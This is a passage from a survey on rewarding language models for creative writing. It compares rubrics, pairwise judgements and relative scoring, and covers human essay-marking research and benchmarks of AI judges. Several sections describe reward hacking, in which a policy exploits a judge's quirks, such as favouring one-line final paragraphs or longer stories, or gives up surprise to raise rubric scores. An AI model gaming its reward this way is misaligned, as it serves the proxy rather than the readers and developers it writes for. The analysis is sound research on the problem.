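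| Start | 4.2 | 4.2 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Best point for readers | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The rubric score rises throughout, while the stories' value to readers peaks and then falls below where it started. At first the stories have more surprise than they need, so trading some of it for coherence improves them. The rubric score doesn't show when this trade stops being worthwhile.

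Some of the assumptions may not hold for fiction. A story can only be so predictable, which limits the damage. Most of a weak model's words may also add little, which leaves room for improvement. If its stories started at 3 on all three attributes, for a total of 9, training would still raise the total to 14.1 even if surprise fell to zero. Surprise may not compete with the listed qualities at all, for example if it comes from fresh images. Developers also usually stop training well before the reward reaches its maximum, or penalise the policy for drifting.

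Yes/no criteria also break the assumption that reward keeps rising with a listed quality. Once the judge accepts a story as coherent, making it more coherent earns no further reward, so training doesn't push the policy to give up more surprise for it. Under relative scoring, the more coherent of two drafts wins even when both are already coherent. Comparing drafts on the listed criteria could therefore reduce surprise more than a checklist would. A judge who picks the better draft overall can reward surprise even if it isn't a listed criterion, but only if the judge notices it.

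Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to keep changing the proxy. They prove that small gains in the proxy also benefit the person, provided the machine doesn't waste resources and the proxy always includes the attributes that currently matter most to the person per unit of resources. For the stories, that would mean adding surprise to the rubric once they became predictable. Motwani and colleagues add criteria during training, but on a fixed schedule, one every 100 steps. Originality comes last, at step 1,200 of 1,300, so that the model doesn't sacrifice coherence for novelty. The theorem suggests choosing each new criterion by checking what the drafts currently lack instead.

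### Ties, trade-offs and double counting

Even a complete rubric has to reduce its verdicts to one number. The furniture rubric's four yes/no criteria allow 16 combinations of verdicts, but its weights of 3, 3, 2 and 2 produce only nine different totals. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, call outputs with the same score an equivalence class. They argue that training pushes a model towards the high-scoring outputs that are easiest to produce.

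For creative writing, ties among the top-scoring outputs matter most. Under a rubric, two poems that meet every criterion get the same reward even if one is far better, so the policy can't learn from their rewards which to prefer. Relative scoring separates them, but if the judge has no real basis for choosing, the policy learns from noise.

A weighted sum also fixes how much meeting one criterion can make up for failing another. Under the furniture rubric, a story that does everything except make its ending matter earns 7 points out of 10. A story that has a brilliant ending but runs to 520 words and gives both sisters the same voice earns 6, though many editors would prefer it. Using a sum assumes that each criterion is worth the same amount whatever else the story does, and Sibley's argument about aesthetic features is a good reason to doubt that. A developer could make a criterion compulsory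 by giving zero to any draft that fails it, but then all the failing drafts would tie.

Overlapping criteria count the same quality more than once. In the rubric from Motwani and colleagues, "Show, Don't Tell" and "Atmosphere & Sensory Detail" both reward sensory detail, while "Thematic Subtlety" and "Show, Don't Tell" both discourage stated morals. Comparing drafts in pairs doesn't solve this, because the double counting happens when the method adds up the win rates. A judge who makes one overall choice between drafts can avoid both double counting and fixed trade-offs between criteria.

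### The formal case for relative rewards

Motwani and colleagues point out that a win rate depends only on how the judge ranks the drafts. Three drafts get the same win rates whether the judge would have scored them 2, 5 and 9 or 7.1, 7.2 and 7.3. This helps with AI judges that give drafts similar scores, but it also means that a draft much better than its rivals gets the same win rate as one that is slightly better.

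The fixed average win rate is less of an advantage than they suggest. They argue that the policy can't push it up, whereas an absolute score can rise without any improvement in quality. But GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a rise in the average doesn't affect the update under either kind of scoring. A fixed average also doesn't prevent reward hacking. If the judge prefers stories that end on a one-line paragraph, drafts that do so will win more often, and such endings will become more common without changing the average.

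What survives is the point that win rates still separate drafts after absolute scores have saturated. Whether that helps depends on the judge, and Motwani and colleagues derive a formula for how much. They define the gain as the expected improvement in quality from writing two drafts and keeping the one the judge prefers:

gain = average difference in quality between two drafts × judge's skill

A judge's skill is its probability of picking the better draft minus one half, with larger differences in quality counting for more. The gain is this skill times the average difference in quality between two drafts. If the drafts differ by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gain is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 when the judge is right 70% of the time and −0.1 × 0.2 = −0.02 when it is right 40% of the time. For a small enough update, training on win rates changes average quality in proportion to this gain.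 Training therefore stalls when the drafts become equally good or the judge can't tell them apart, and it makes the writing worse when the judge tends to prefer the poorer draft.

An intermediate step in the proof shows that, for any reward, a small update improves average quality if the reward is positively correlated with quality. Absolute scores can meet that condition too, so the proof doesn't show that relative scoring is better. The comparison depends on which of a judge's outputs follows quality more closely, which the proof can't determine. The proof also assumes that every draft has one true quality.

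The same appendix also gives a separate argument for judging one criterion at a time. When two drafts are close, an overall verdict that weighs *K* criteria equally carries about 1/*K*² as much statistical information about any one criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone. For 13 criteria, that is 1/169.

This exaggerates the practical advantage. Judging each criterion separately takes 13 verdicts, and 13 overall verdicts would narrow the ratio to 1/13. Under the same assumptions, 13 separate verdicts and 13 independent overall verdicts are equally informative about which draft is better overall. But a judge asked the same question 13 times would probably repeat its mistakes, so asking different questions may still help.

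### Mixed tastes

The Bradley–Terry formula gives each text a single score for all judges. Suppose 60% of judges mildly prefer a rhymed poem and 40% strongly prefer one in free verse. The rhymed poem's fitted score is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If rhyme is worth 1 unit more to each judge in the majority and 5 units less to each judge in the minority, free verse is better by 1.4 units on average, but the choices don't show this because they record only which poem each judge preferred, not by how much.

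How much rhyme the policy then writes depends on the penalty for drifting from its starting point. If its writing starts out half rhymed, the odds of rhyme in the ideal solution are e^(0.41/β), where β is the penalty's strength. At β = 1 the policy writes 60% rhyme, at β = 0.1 it writes 98%, and with no penalty it writes only rhyme. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) adds that even an evenly split population can produce this collapse, because a small error in the reward model is enough to put one option ahead.

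In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study the general problem of "hidden context", which is anything that affects the judges' choices but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who made each choice. They prove that, with unlimited choices between randomly selected pairs, the fitted rewards rank texts by their average chance of being preferred to the others, as does a voting rule called the Borda count.

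The Borda count can overrule a majority. Suppose we add a weaker free-verse poem. The 60% rank the rhymed poem first, the good free-verse poem second and the weak one third. The 40% rank the good free-verse poem first, the weak one second and the rhymed poem third.

| Poem | Against rhymed | Against good free verse | Against weak free verse | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymed | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
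| Good free verse | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Weak free verse | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The good free verse now gets the highest reward, although 60% of judges still prefer the rhymed poem to it. Without the weak poem, the rhymed one would come first. A policy's reward for rhyme can therefore depend on which other poems are in the dataset. Win rates within a group of drafts use the same calculation, so relative scoring has this problem too if its judges have mixed tastes.

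Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that the fitted ranking matches the average benefit to the judges if their disagreements act like random noise that is the same for every text. A split over rhyme breaks this condition because it affects rhymed and unrhymed poems in opposite ways. In general, no method can recover the average benefit from choices alone. The Borda count usually gives too little weight to extreme reactions, such as those of a few readers who adore a strange poem. The researchers note that this could be an advantage, since catering to whoever feels most strongly is also risky.

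They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each text instead of one score. They tried it on chatbot data in which some judges had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. When they trained one version on both kinds of choices, differences between the responses explained 53% of the variation in predicted scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness choices alone and 77% for the harmlessness choices alone. A model like this could flag poems that divide readers, but a developer would still have to decide which readers to please.

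### Which draft won, but not by how much

Pairwise choices don't record how strongly a judge prefers one response to another, and this causes trouble even when there is only one judge. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove that no method using only choices between responses can always find the version of a model that a developer prefers, even if the developer's tastes are consistent. Suppose one version repairs a story that made no sense, while another improves a single word in each of two good stories. The second version wins on two prompts out of three, though the developer may care far more about the repaired story.

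A Bradley–Terry model estimates how strongly people prefer one text to another from how often they choose each. But nearly everyone would choose a story without a typo over the same story with one, and nearly everyone would choose a coherent story over gibberish, so the frequencies are almost the same even though the second difference matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one choice for each pair, so they don't record how often people would choose each text.

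Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, who mention creative writing as a field that depends on human feedback, examine how large the loss can be. In their model, training selects among strategies that the model already has. One of their examples works as follows if the strategies are writing styles and the model must use one style for all three prompts:

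| Style | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornate | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Experimental | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Plain | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

The plain style has the highest total but never comes first. The Borda count gives 2 points for first place and 1 for second, so ornate gets 4 points, plain 3 and experimental 2. Training on choices therefore selects the ornate style. Zhao and colleagues call an option like the plain style a "compromise candidate".

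Any method that learns only from choices provably does badly for some set of values, even with unlimited and error-free data. The shortfall, as a ratio, can grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. This worst-case result assumes that the model can't always tell which strategy suits which prompt. A model that recognised when to be ornate and when to be experimental would avoid the problem in the table.

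A few absolute scores would remove much of the worst-case loss. The number of scores needed grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, and some of the scores could just flag very poor responses. This is the best theoretical argument for combining absolute scores with pairwise preferences. But the scores have to measure value, and a rubric total would do that only if going from 0.4 to 0.6 were worth as much as going from 0.8 to 1.0. The way people write rubrics doesn't guarantee this.

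Whitfill and Slocum instead ask people how much they would pay to replace one response with another. They collected these amounts for over 25,000 pairs of chatbot responses. Giving an amount took people roughly 6–10% longer than making a simple choice. Training on the amounts reduced the error in predicting new amounts by 56% compared with training on choices. Some of that reduction is unsurprising, since only the model trained on amounts had learned to predict them. The method also rescales each person's amounts to have the same spread, so it can't show that one person cares more about poetry in general than another.

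### Preferences that go round in a circle

Suppose one judge ranks three poems A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can represent these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices gives all three poems the same reward. Relative scoring within the group also produces a tie, because each poem has the same average win rate against the other two.

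Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent the majority's preferences only if they contain no cycle, in which most judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If three judges each rank three poems at random, the chance of a cycle is about 6%. They also show that the chance of at least one cycle quickly approaches certainty as the number of texts grows, even if some rankings are more likely than others. This probably overstates the problem for fiction, since real readers agree about many texts, and a single cycle among thousands of drafts may involve only a few of nearly equal merit.

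Preference cycles do provide a rigorous argument for relative rewards. Swamy and colleagues reward each output with its win rate against the policy's other outputs. They prove that the average of the policies during training approaches a mix that no alternative beats more than half the time. For the three poems, that mix is each poem a third of the time.

The guarantee applies to the average over the whole run, whereas developers normally keep one policy from near the end. This matters because, as *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) explains, a system that beats its current self is sure to beat its earlier selves only if there are no cycles. With a cycle, a policy could switch from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, beating its previous version each time, and end up where it started. Swamy and colleagues tested their method on simulated control tasks, not on writing.

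This kind of training doesn't necessarily protect minority tastes either. Liu and colleagues study a related method that trains two models to beat each other. They prove that, without a penalty for drifting, it produces a mix of texts only if no single text beats every other by a majority. If the only texts are the rhymed poem and the good free verse, the rhymed poem beats the other, so the policy would write only that. Under their assumptions, a universal winner becomes unlikely as the number of texts grows. But even without one, if every rhymed poem beat every free-verse poem by 60 to 40, the final mix would contain only rhymed poems, because any mix that included free verse would lose to the same mix without it.

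### How much a choice, a checklist or a critique can carry

A choice between two drafts carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes/no question. The furniture rubric's four verdicts carry up to four bits, and combining them into a weighted total keeps at most 3.2. The actual amount is often much lower. For example, the verdict on a criterion that 95% of drafts meet carries only about 0.3 bits, because it is nearly always the same.

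A written critique can carry far more information, since it can identify the line that fails, explain why and suggest a replacement. Shan and Shao note that critiques are hard to turn into a number. They describe yes/no checklists as easy to add up but coarse, and place criteria with several described levels between critiques and checklists.

The amount of information is a poor guide to its value, though. A single choice can reflect anything the reader noticed, including a surprise that nobody thought to list, while four verdicts cover only the four questions in the rubric. But a choice doesn't show which quality decided it, so a reward model has to infer that from many pairs. If the judges' favourite poems also tend to be longer, the model may learn to reward length.

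### What theory leaves to experiment

The formulas contain quantities that nobody can derive. Whether training on a rubric removes surprise depends on how much surprise competes with the listed criteria in actual stories, and on how long training continues. The value of relative scoring depends on how often a judge picks the better of two drafts that both satisfy the rubric, and on whether the judge can still do this after the policy has adapted to it.

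When readers' tastes differ, how much a single reward loses depends on how their preferences are distributed, which is unknown. It will lose little if most disagreement is random, but a great deal if readers belong to camps that want different kinds of poem. In that case, collecting more choices without recording who made them won't help.

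## How people judge writing by criteria and by comparison

Two examiners often give the same essay different marks, so schools began studying how well judges recognise the better text long before AI developers did.

England's exam boards normally use a rubric, which they call a mark scheme. For the English Language GCSE, which students take at about 16, one examiner reads each essay and gives it one mark for content and organisation and another for technical accuracy. The mark scheme describes several levels of performance for each, and the examiner picks a level and then an exact mark within it.

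### Comparing essays instead of marking them

In comparative judgement, examiners see two essays at a time and choose the better one. A statistical model, usually Bradley–Terry, then turns the choices into a score for each essay, as in RLHF. *Marking reliability studies 2017* (Holmes, Black and Morin) traces the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who suggested in 1927 that people are more consistent when comparing two things than when assessing one alone. Alastair Pollitt, an assessment researcher, began promoting comparative judgement as a replacement for marking in the early 2000s. One attraction is that a harsh examiner and a lenient one can still agree on which of two essays is better.

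Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, tested the method on GCSE English essays. Fifteen experienced examiners compared pairs, ranked packs of ten, and used a simplified mark scheme in which they chose a level for each of the two criteria but no exact mark within it. Each method had its own set of 150 essays. Comparing a pair took 3.65 minutes on average, and marking an essay under the simplified scheme took 3.13 minutes, while ordinary marking takes about 8.92 minutes per essay.

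The table shows some of the results. Reliability is how closely a method's scores would match if different examiners used it, and its maximum is 1. The last column gives the correlation between the method's scores and the same students' marks for a similar essay in another exam.

| Method | Judgements per essay | Examiner hours per 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with other essay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
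| Full mark scheme | 1 | 149 | 0.61–0.73 (earlier research) | 0.60–0.64 |
| Simplified mark scheme | 1 | 52 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Simplified mark scheme | 3 | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 3 | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Comparing pairs | 4 | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Comparing pairs | 10 | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Comparing pairs | 18.67 | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |

Three examiners with a short rubric took about as long as one examiner with the full mark scheme, and their combined scores better predicted scores on the other essay. Comparing pairs needed about twice as much examiner time to predict them equally well. The ranking of the three new methods is uncertain because they were tested on different essays and the differences in their correlations weren't statistically significant. Their reliability figures were also calculated with different formulas, so small gaps between them mean little.

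No More Marking, which sells comparative judgement to schools, says in *How long does it take to assess one class’s essays* that comparing two essays takes 20 to 30 seconds. At that speed, a teacher could assess a class of 30 in two and a half hours. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, calculate that judging a pair of 500-word essays in 23 seconds would mean reading almost 3,000 words per minute. Judges could work that fast if the essays were much shorter or if they remembered them from earlier pairs.

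### Why comparisons look so reliable

In comparative judgement, unlike ordinary marking, judges see essays side by side, many judges see each essay, and a statistical model combines their verdicts. Benton and Gallacher separated the effects of these differences using 150 GCSE essays, each a diary entry or blog of about 500 words on the theme "and it made me change my mind". Seventeen examiners had marked every essay, and sixteen others had compared random pairs, giving each essay about 13 judgements.

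The researchers used the examiners' marks to simulate the comparison study. For each pair of essays a judge had compared, they looked up the marks that one of the 17 examiners had given both essays and counted the essay with the higher mark as the winner, choosing at random if the marks were equal. They then fitted scores to these simulated comparisons in the usual way. These scores predicted the students' other English results about as well as scores from the real comparisons did, even though the comparison judges had marked that exam paper before and the 17 examiners had not.

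Seeing two essays side by side therefore seems to have added nothing. The advantage over ordinary marking came from collecting more judgements and adjusting for differences between examiners. For training, this suggests that scoring drafts separately and ranking them by score could work as well as comparing them directly, if the judge's scores are fine enough to distinguish the drafts. But the result depends on pooling judgements from many people with different blind spots, and asking the same AI judge many times doesn't provide that variety.

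Holmes and colleagues at Ofqual, England's exams regulator, measured how closely individual examiners agreed with the principal examiner. For each of three history questions, 12 to 15 examiners ranked 60 answers. On average, their rankings had a correlation of 0.59 with the principal examiner's, compared with 0.57 for examiners who used a mark scheme, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the examiners compared pairs instead, the combined scale had a reliability of about 0.88. That figure is not directly comparable with the 0.57 for individual examiners, because it measures the reliability of a whole panel's scores after more than 20 judgements per answer.

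That study also combined listed qualities with comparison. The examiners chose between answers using a diagram that the principal examiners had drawn up to show what makes a good answer.

### How choosing the pairs can inflate reliability

Some comparative judgement systems save time by pairing essays whose provisional scores are close, since comparing a brilliant essay with a terrible one provides little information. This adaptive pairing can make the scores look much more reliable than they are. In Bramley's simulations for *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, the usual reliability statistic exceeded 0.8 even for random data.

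If an essay wins its first few comparisons by luck, judges then compare it mostly with other early winners. They seldom compare it with the weaker essays that could reveal the mistake, so the lucky and unlucky essays stay far apart on the scale. The statistic counts that spread as real differences in quality.

Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, found the same problem with real English essays. Reliability was 0.97 under the adaptive system, but 0.82 when judges compared every essay in a subset with every other. In a separate study with random pairs it was only 0.70, yet the scores correlated slightly more strongly with the principal examiner's marks. A developer who collects preferences adaptively should check the scores against choices between random pairs.

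### What a list of criteria misses

A method can give consistent scores and still miss what makes a piece of writing good. Education researcher Royce Sadler argues in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (2009) that this often happens with rubrics, even when assessors make no mistakes. He is writing about university work that has no single right answer, including creative work. Published essay rubrics commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once gathered more than 50 from such rubrics and could have continued. Any usable rubric therefore leaves most criteria out, and some works will owe their quality to something it omits.

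University teachers told Sadler about work that seemed brilliant but wasn't outstanding on every criterion, and about work that did well on every criterion but seemed mediocre. Some teachers adjusted the criterion scores until the total matched their overall impression. Others could identify the quality that explained the mismatch, but couldn't consider it because they had promised students to grade only on the listed criteria. Sadler also observes that assessors often agree on a grade while disagreeing substantially about the criteria.

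This is much like the halo effect that could explain some of the AI judge's verdicts on the eight butterfly poems. It also makes it harder to check an AI judge against human rubric scores. If people decide on the total first and then fill in the criteria, an AI judge could match their totals without applying any criterion the way they would.

Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with colleagues, and he doesn't estimate how often the problems he describes occur. His argument also assumes that each work has a true grade, though he admits this raises the question of what a true grade would be. For ordinary school essays, the problem may be small on average. In Benton and Gallacher's study, the comparison scores correlated at 0.80 with the average mark from 17 examiners. The highest correlation they could expect was about 0.85, because the comparison scores weren't perfectly reliable, so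 the two methods measured nearly the same thing. A few exceptional essays could still get the wrong score without changing the correlation much, and a developer who wants exceptional stories would care most about those essays.

He proposes a demanding test for a set of criteria. Nobody should be able to find or create an outstanding work that doesn't excel on all of them, or a work that is strong on all of them but isn't good. Reinforcement learning effectively runs the second part of this test, because it searches for drafts that score highly, and people can then read those drafts to judge whether they are good.

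### Criteria as incentives and as feedback

A rubric can also change how people write. No More Marking's *How to write a good rubric (for humans and AI)* describes a national assessment of about 4,000 student essays on the Battle of Hastings. Human and AI judges compared the essays, and an AI system later checked every factual claim in a sample of them. Essays with more false statements got higher scores on average. One of the best essays gave the wrong month for the battle in its first sentence, while one of the worst had no factual errors because it said very little.

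Writers have more chances to make mistakes in longer and more ambitious essays, so a rubric that penalises every error encourages short, safe writing. No More Marking has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and it doesn't say how strong the relationship was. In fiction, too, a rubric that deducts points for clichés, inconsistencies and stated morals could teach a model to attempt less, even if each deduction is fair. Sibley argued that some features rule out a quality. This supports penalising certain faults, but it doesn't show that a story with fewer faults is better.

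The best argument for rubrics in schools is that they give feedback. A student who learns that her essay is well organised but has a narrow vocabulary knows what to work on, which she couldn't learn from a rank of 40th out of 150. Some examiners in Walland and Benton's study worried that even the simplified mark scheme gave too little detail. But this feedback is only as good as the criterion scores, and Sadler observed that assessors disagree about those.

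### When ratings and choices disagree

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) compared ratings with pairwise choices as feedback on a language model's responses. People rated individual responses from 1 to 7 and separately chose between pairs of the same responses, with ties allowed in both cases. The responses answered a mixture of general instructions, and few were creative writing. For 500 pairs, the researchers checked whether people chose the response with the higher rating.

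The ratings and choices disagreed for 59.4% of pairs. In most of these disagreements, one format produced a tie and the other a winner. The two formats produced opposite winners for 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both produced a winner.

The paper doesn't establish that the same people gave both the ratings and the choices, so some of the disagreement could be between people. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's choices and the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called a tie. By the same rule, ratings and choices agreed about 63% of the time, so the change of format may have added little to the disagreement between people. A better test would have each person rate and compare the same texts, then repeat both tasks some weeks later.

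There is some evidence that people value different things when comparing responses than when rating them individually. In one example, people comparing two responses preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people rating them individually marked the denser one down for its density and for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract mentions an opposite case, in which density helped in ratings, so these examples don't show which qualities either method favours in general.

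The evaluation format also affected which training data seemed better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. Human judges compared the selected responses with those of a reference model. The win rate was 33.9% without selection, 39.2% with the ratings-trained model, and 45.1% with the choice-trained model. When people instead rated the responses individually, the two reward models produced similar gains of 5 and 4.3 percentage points. A study that both trains on comparisons and evaluates by them may therefore overstate the benefit of that training.

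### Experts without criteria, and with fourteen

Creativity researchers often avoid criteria. In the Consensual Assessment Technique, which the psychologist Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982, judges with experience in a field independently rate a set of works for creativity. The researchers don't train the judges or define creativity for them, and ask them to rate the works relative to one another instead of against an absolute standard. A work counts as creative if suitable judges agree that it is.

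Ratings of creative writing depend heavily on who the judges are. In a 2008 study by James Kaufman, John Baer and colleagues, 10 experts and 106 non-experts rated the creativity of 205 poems. The non-experts were inconsistent with one another, and their ratings didn't match the experts'. Averaging over enough non-experts would give a stable score, but that score still wouldn't measure expert opinion.

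Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues took the opposite approach in *Art or Artifice?* (2023), with 14 yes/no tests for short stories. They based these on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a psychological test from the 1960s that measures fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Ten writing experts applied the 14 tests to 12 stories from the *New Yorker* and 36 that language models wrote from one-sentence summaries of the same plots. The *New Yorker* stories passed three to ten times as many tests as the models' stories, depending on the model. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of that gap is now of historical interest.

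The experts agreed only moderately on individual tests but more closely on how many tests a story passed. This fits Sadler's observation about grades and criteria, and suggests that people's rubric judgments are more reliable for scoring a story overall than for identifying what is wrong with it.

### Readers who prefer the AI poems

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, Porter and Machery (2024) asked people with little experience of poetry to judge poems by ten well-known poets, from Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and imitations by GPT-3.5. The researchers used the first five imitations the model wrote for each poet, without selecting the best. In one experiment, 1,634 people guessed which poems were written by humans and were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

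In another experiment, 696 people rated ten of the poems on 14 qualities, from 1 to 7. They rated the AI poems about one point higher for overall quality than the human poems, and every AI poem had a higher average than every human poem. Originality was the only quality without a significant difference. Telling people that a poem was by AI rather than a human lowered its overall quality rating by about 0.8 points, regardless of who wrote it.

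The average correlation between the 14 ratings was 0.77. Readers who liked a poem tended to rate it highly for imagery, rhythm, wit and nearly everything else, so their 14 ratings provided much less information than 14 independent ratings would have.

Porter and Machery think that readers preferred the AI poems partly because they were easier to understand. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, agrees, but in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024) he criticises both the AI poems and the choice of human ones. He finds almost no original thought, metaphor or phrase in the 50 AI poems. One mostly copies the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, and nearly all the others have the same simple metres and rhyme schemes. A rule based on a few stanza and rhyme patterns correctly identifies about 88% of the poems, so a few examples would probably have been enough for people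 to learn to tell the AI poems from the human ones.

Davis also notes that most of the human poets weren't writing for a mass audience, and that Robert Frost or Rudyard Kipling might have done better. The ratings experiment included only five human poems, so the choice of poems could matter a lot. Davis still considers a preference for the cheerful, shallow poems perfectly reasonable, though he thinks the real Whitman poem is plainly better than its imitation. A similar pattern appeared in the 1920s, when the critic I. A. Richards gave his students 13 poems without the authors' names. According to George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, many praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes and disliked a sonnet by John Donne.

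Even before large language models, whether machine or human poems did better could depend on the criterion. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) summarises a 2018 test of Deepspeare, an early poetry generator, in which its poems did better than human poems on rhyme and metre but worse on emotion and readability.

*Authorship attribution and aesthetic evaluation of AI poetry* (2026) found that readers of Japanese haiku were close to chance at recognising the work of several recent models, though some models were easier to detect. How much readers liked a haiku was much more closely related to whether they thought a human had written it than to whether they were right. A model may therefore pass as human in such a test by pleasing readers, without writing as human poets do.

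In *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026), five native speakers studying Korean literature ranked 40 sets of three poems by how naturally they read as human work. Out of 80 points, the human poems averaged 48.8 and ordinary GPT-5.2 poems averaged 26.2. GPT-5.2 poems written with guidance on form averaged 45.0, which wasn't significantly different from the human score. The readers agreed only modestly, at 0.378 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because they ranked the poems by naturalness, the result doesn't show which ones they would have considered best.

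### Two groups of readers, two rewards

The clearest split between expert and general readers comes from a study of prose. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), 28 experts with graduate training in creative writing and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and AI excerpts. When the models worked only from a prompt, the experts preferred the human writing for quality by odds of nearly eight to one, while general readers preferred the AI writing by odds of 1.8 to one. The experts' preference reversed when the researchers trained a model on an author's books.

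The trained readers agreed moderately about quality (0.41, again with 0 as chance), whereas the general readers hardly agreed at all (0.08). The trained readers' choices would therefore give a reward model a clearer pattern to learn, which might lead a developer to use experts. But agreement can come from shared training and conventions as well as from a better eye for quality, and general readers may disagree because their tastes differ rather than because they judge carelessly.

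The school studies could check their scores against another measure, such as the same student's essay in another exam, though this check is imperfect because examiners with similar standards marked both essays. The studies of poems and stories mostly compare one group's opinions with another's, or ask readers who wrote the text. For the prompted prose excerpts, a reward model would score the human style higher if trained on the experts' choices and the AI style higher if trained on the general readers' choices. Either model could predict its own readers' choices well, but those choices can't show which style is better writing.

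## How well AI judges predict people's choices between creative texts

Researchers usually test an AI judge or reward model on pairs of texts for which they already know which one people preferred. Its accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks that text or gives it the higher score. Random guessing gets about 50%. The best achievable accuracy is usually well below 100%, because readers disagree about creative writing.

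### Stories that Reddit readers upvoted

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its pairs from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. Each pair has two stories for the same prompt, and the one with more upvotes counts as preferred.

Earlier stories have more time to collect upvotes, so the researchers kept a pair only if the winner appeared after the loser. They also dropped stories with fewer than ten upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. The longer story still won 65% of the remaining pairs, so they discarded pairs until winners were shorter as often as they were longer, and by similar amounts. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs of newer stories.

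These controls made a large difference. Small reward models trained on much larger but less filtered sets levelled off at 65% accuracy without the control for posting time and at 70% without the control for length. The model trained without the length control was strongly biased toward the longer story.

| Judge | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on LitBench | 78% |
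| Generative reward model, trained on LitBench | 78% |
| Generative reward model, trained to explain its choice first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |

The Bradley–Terry model scores each story alone, while the generative model reads both stories and outputs "A" or "B". Their equal accuracy suggests that seeing the stories side by side added little, much as Benton and Gallacher found with school essays. Their shared training data seems to matter most, because the best Bradley–Terry model was also a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Noise in the upvotes may also limit both models to the same accuracy. Fein and colleagues don't report how often individual readers agree with the upvotes, so it is unclear how much more accurate the models could become.

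The researchers helped the prompted judges by trying several prompts, including some that asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and using the most accurate one for each family of models. They also showed each pair in both orders. Stronger models have appeared since, so the best prompted judges can probably now score above 73%.

### What an upvote measures

Fein and colleagues acknowledge that upvotes partly reflect an author's reputation, the time of posting and the forum's taste for jokes. They read 50 pairs and found that winners often had a twist or a clever punchline. One prompt asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer. In the winning story, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then pours out some shampoo and starts washing her hair.

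The researchers also fitted a simple model to features that a program had extracted from the stories, and the model correctly predicted 61% of choices. Detailed inner thoughts, witty or dark dialogue and stories about storytelling counted in a story's favour, while long passages of world-building counted against it. The researchers take this as evidence that upvotes reflect the quality of the writing, but one would expect the same pattern from a forum that likes quick, funny stories.

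The best trained model was much less accurate at predicting other people's preferences. On five other sets of pairs, most of which compare AI-written or edited texts, its accuracy was 47%, 48%, 50%, 54% and 67%. The 47% was on pairs from *Art or Artifice?*, which compared *New Yorker* stories with AI versions. Both the texts and the readers' tastes differ from those in LitBench, so these results don't show which difference caused the drop.

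In a further check, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and the reward model picked the best and worst for each prompt. Crowd-workers who saw these two stories chose the model's favourite 56.4% of the time. This is a small margin over chance for stories the model ranked first and last out of 64, though Fein and colleagues present it as validation. Part of the reason may be that general readers agree so little with one another that no judge could have done much better. The paper doesn't report how often one crowd-worker agreed with the rest, which would help to settle this.

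### Pairs without obvious mistakes

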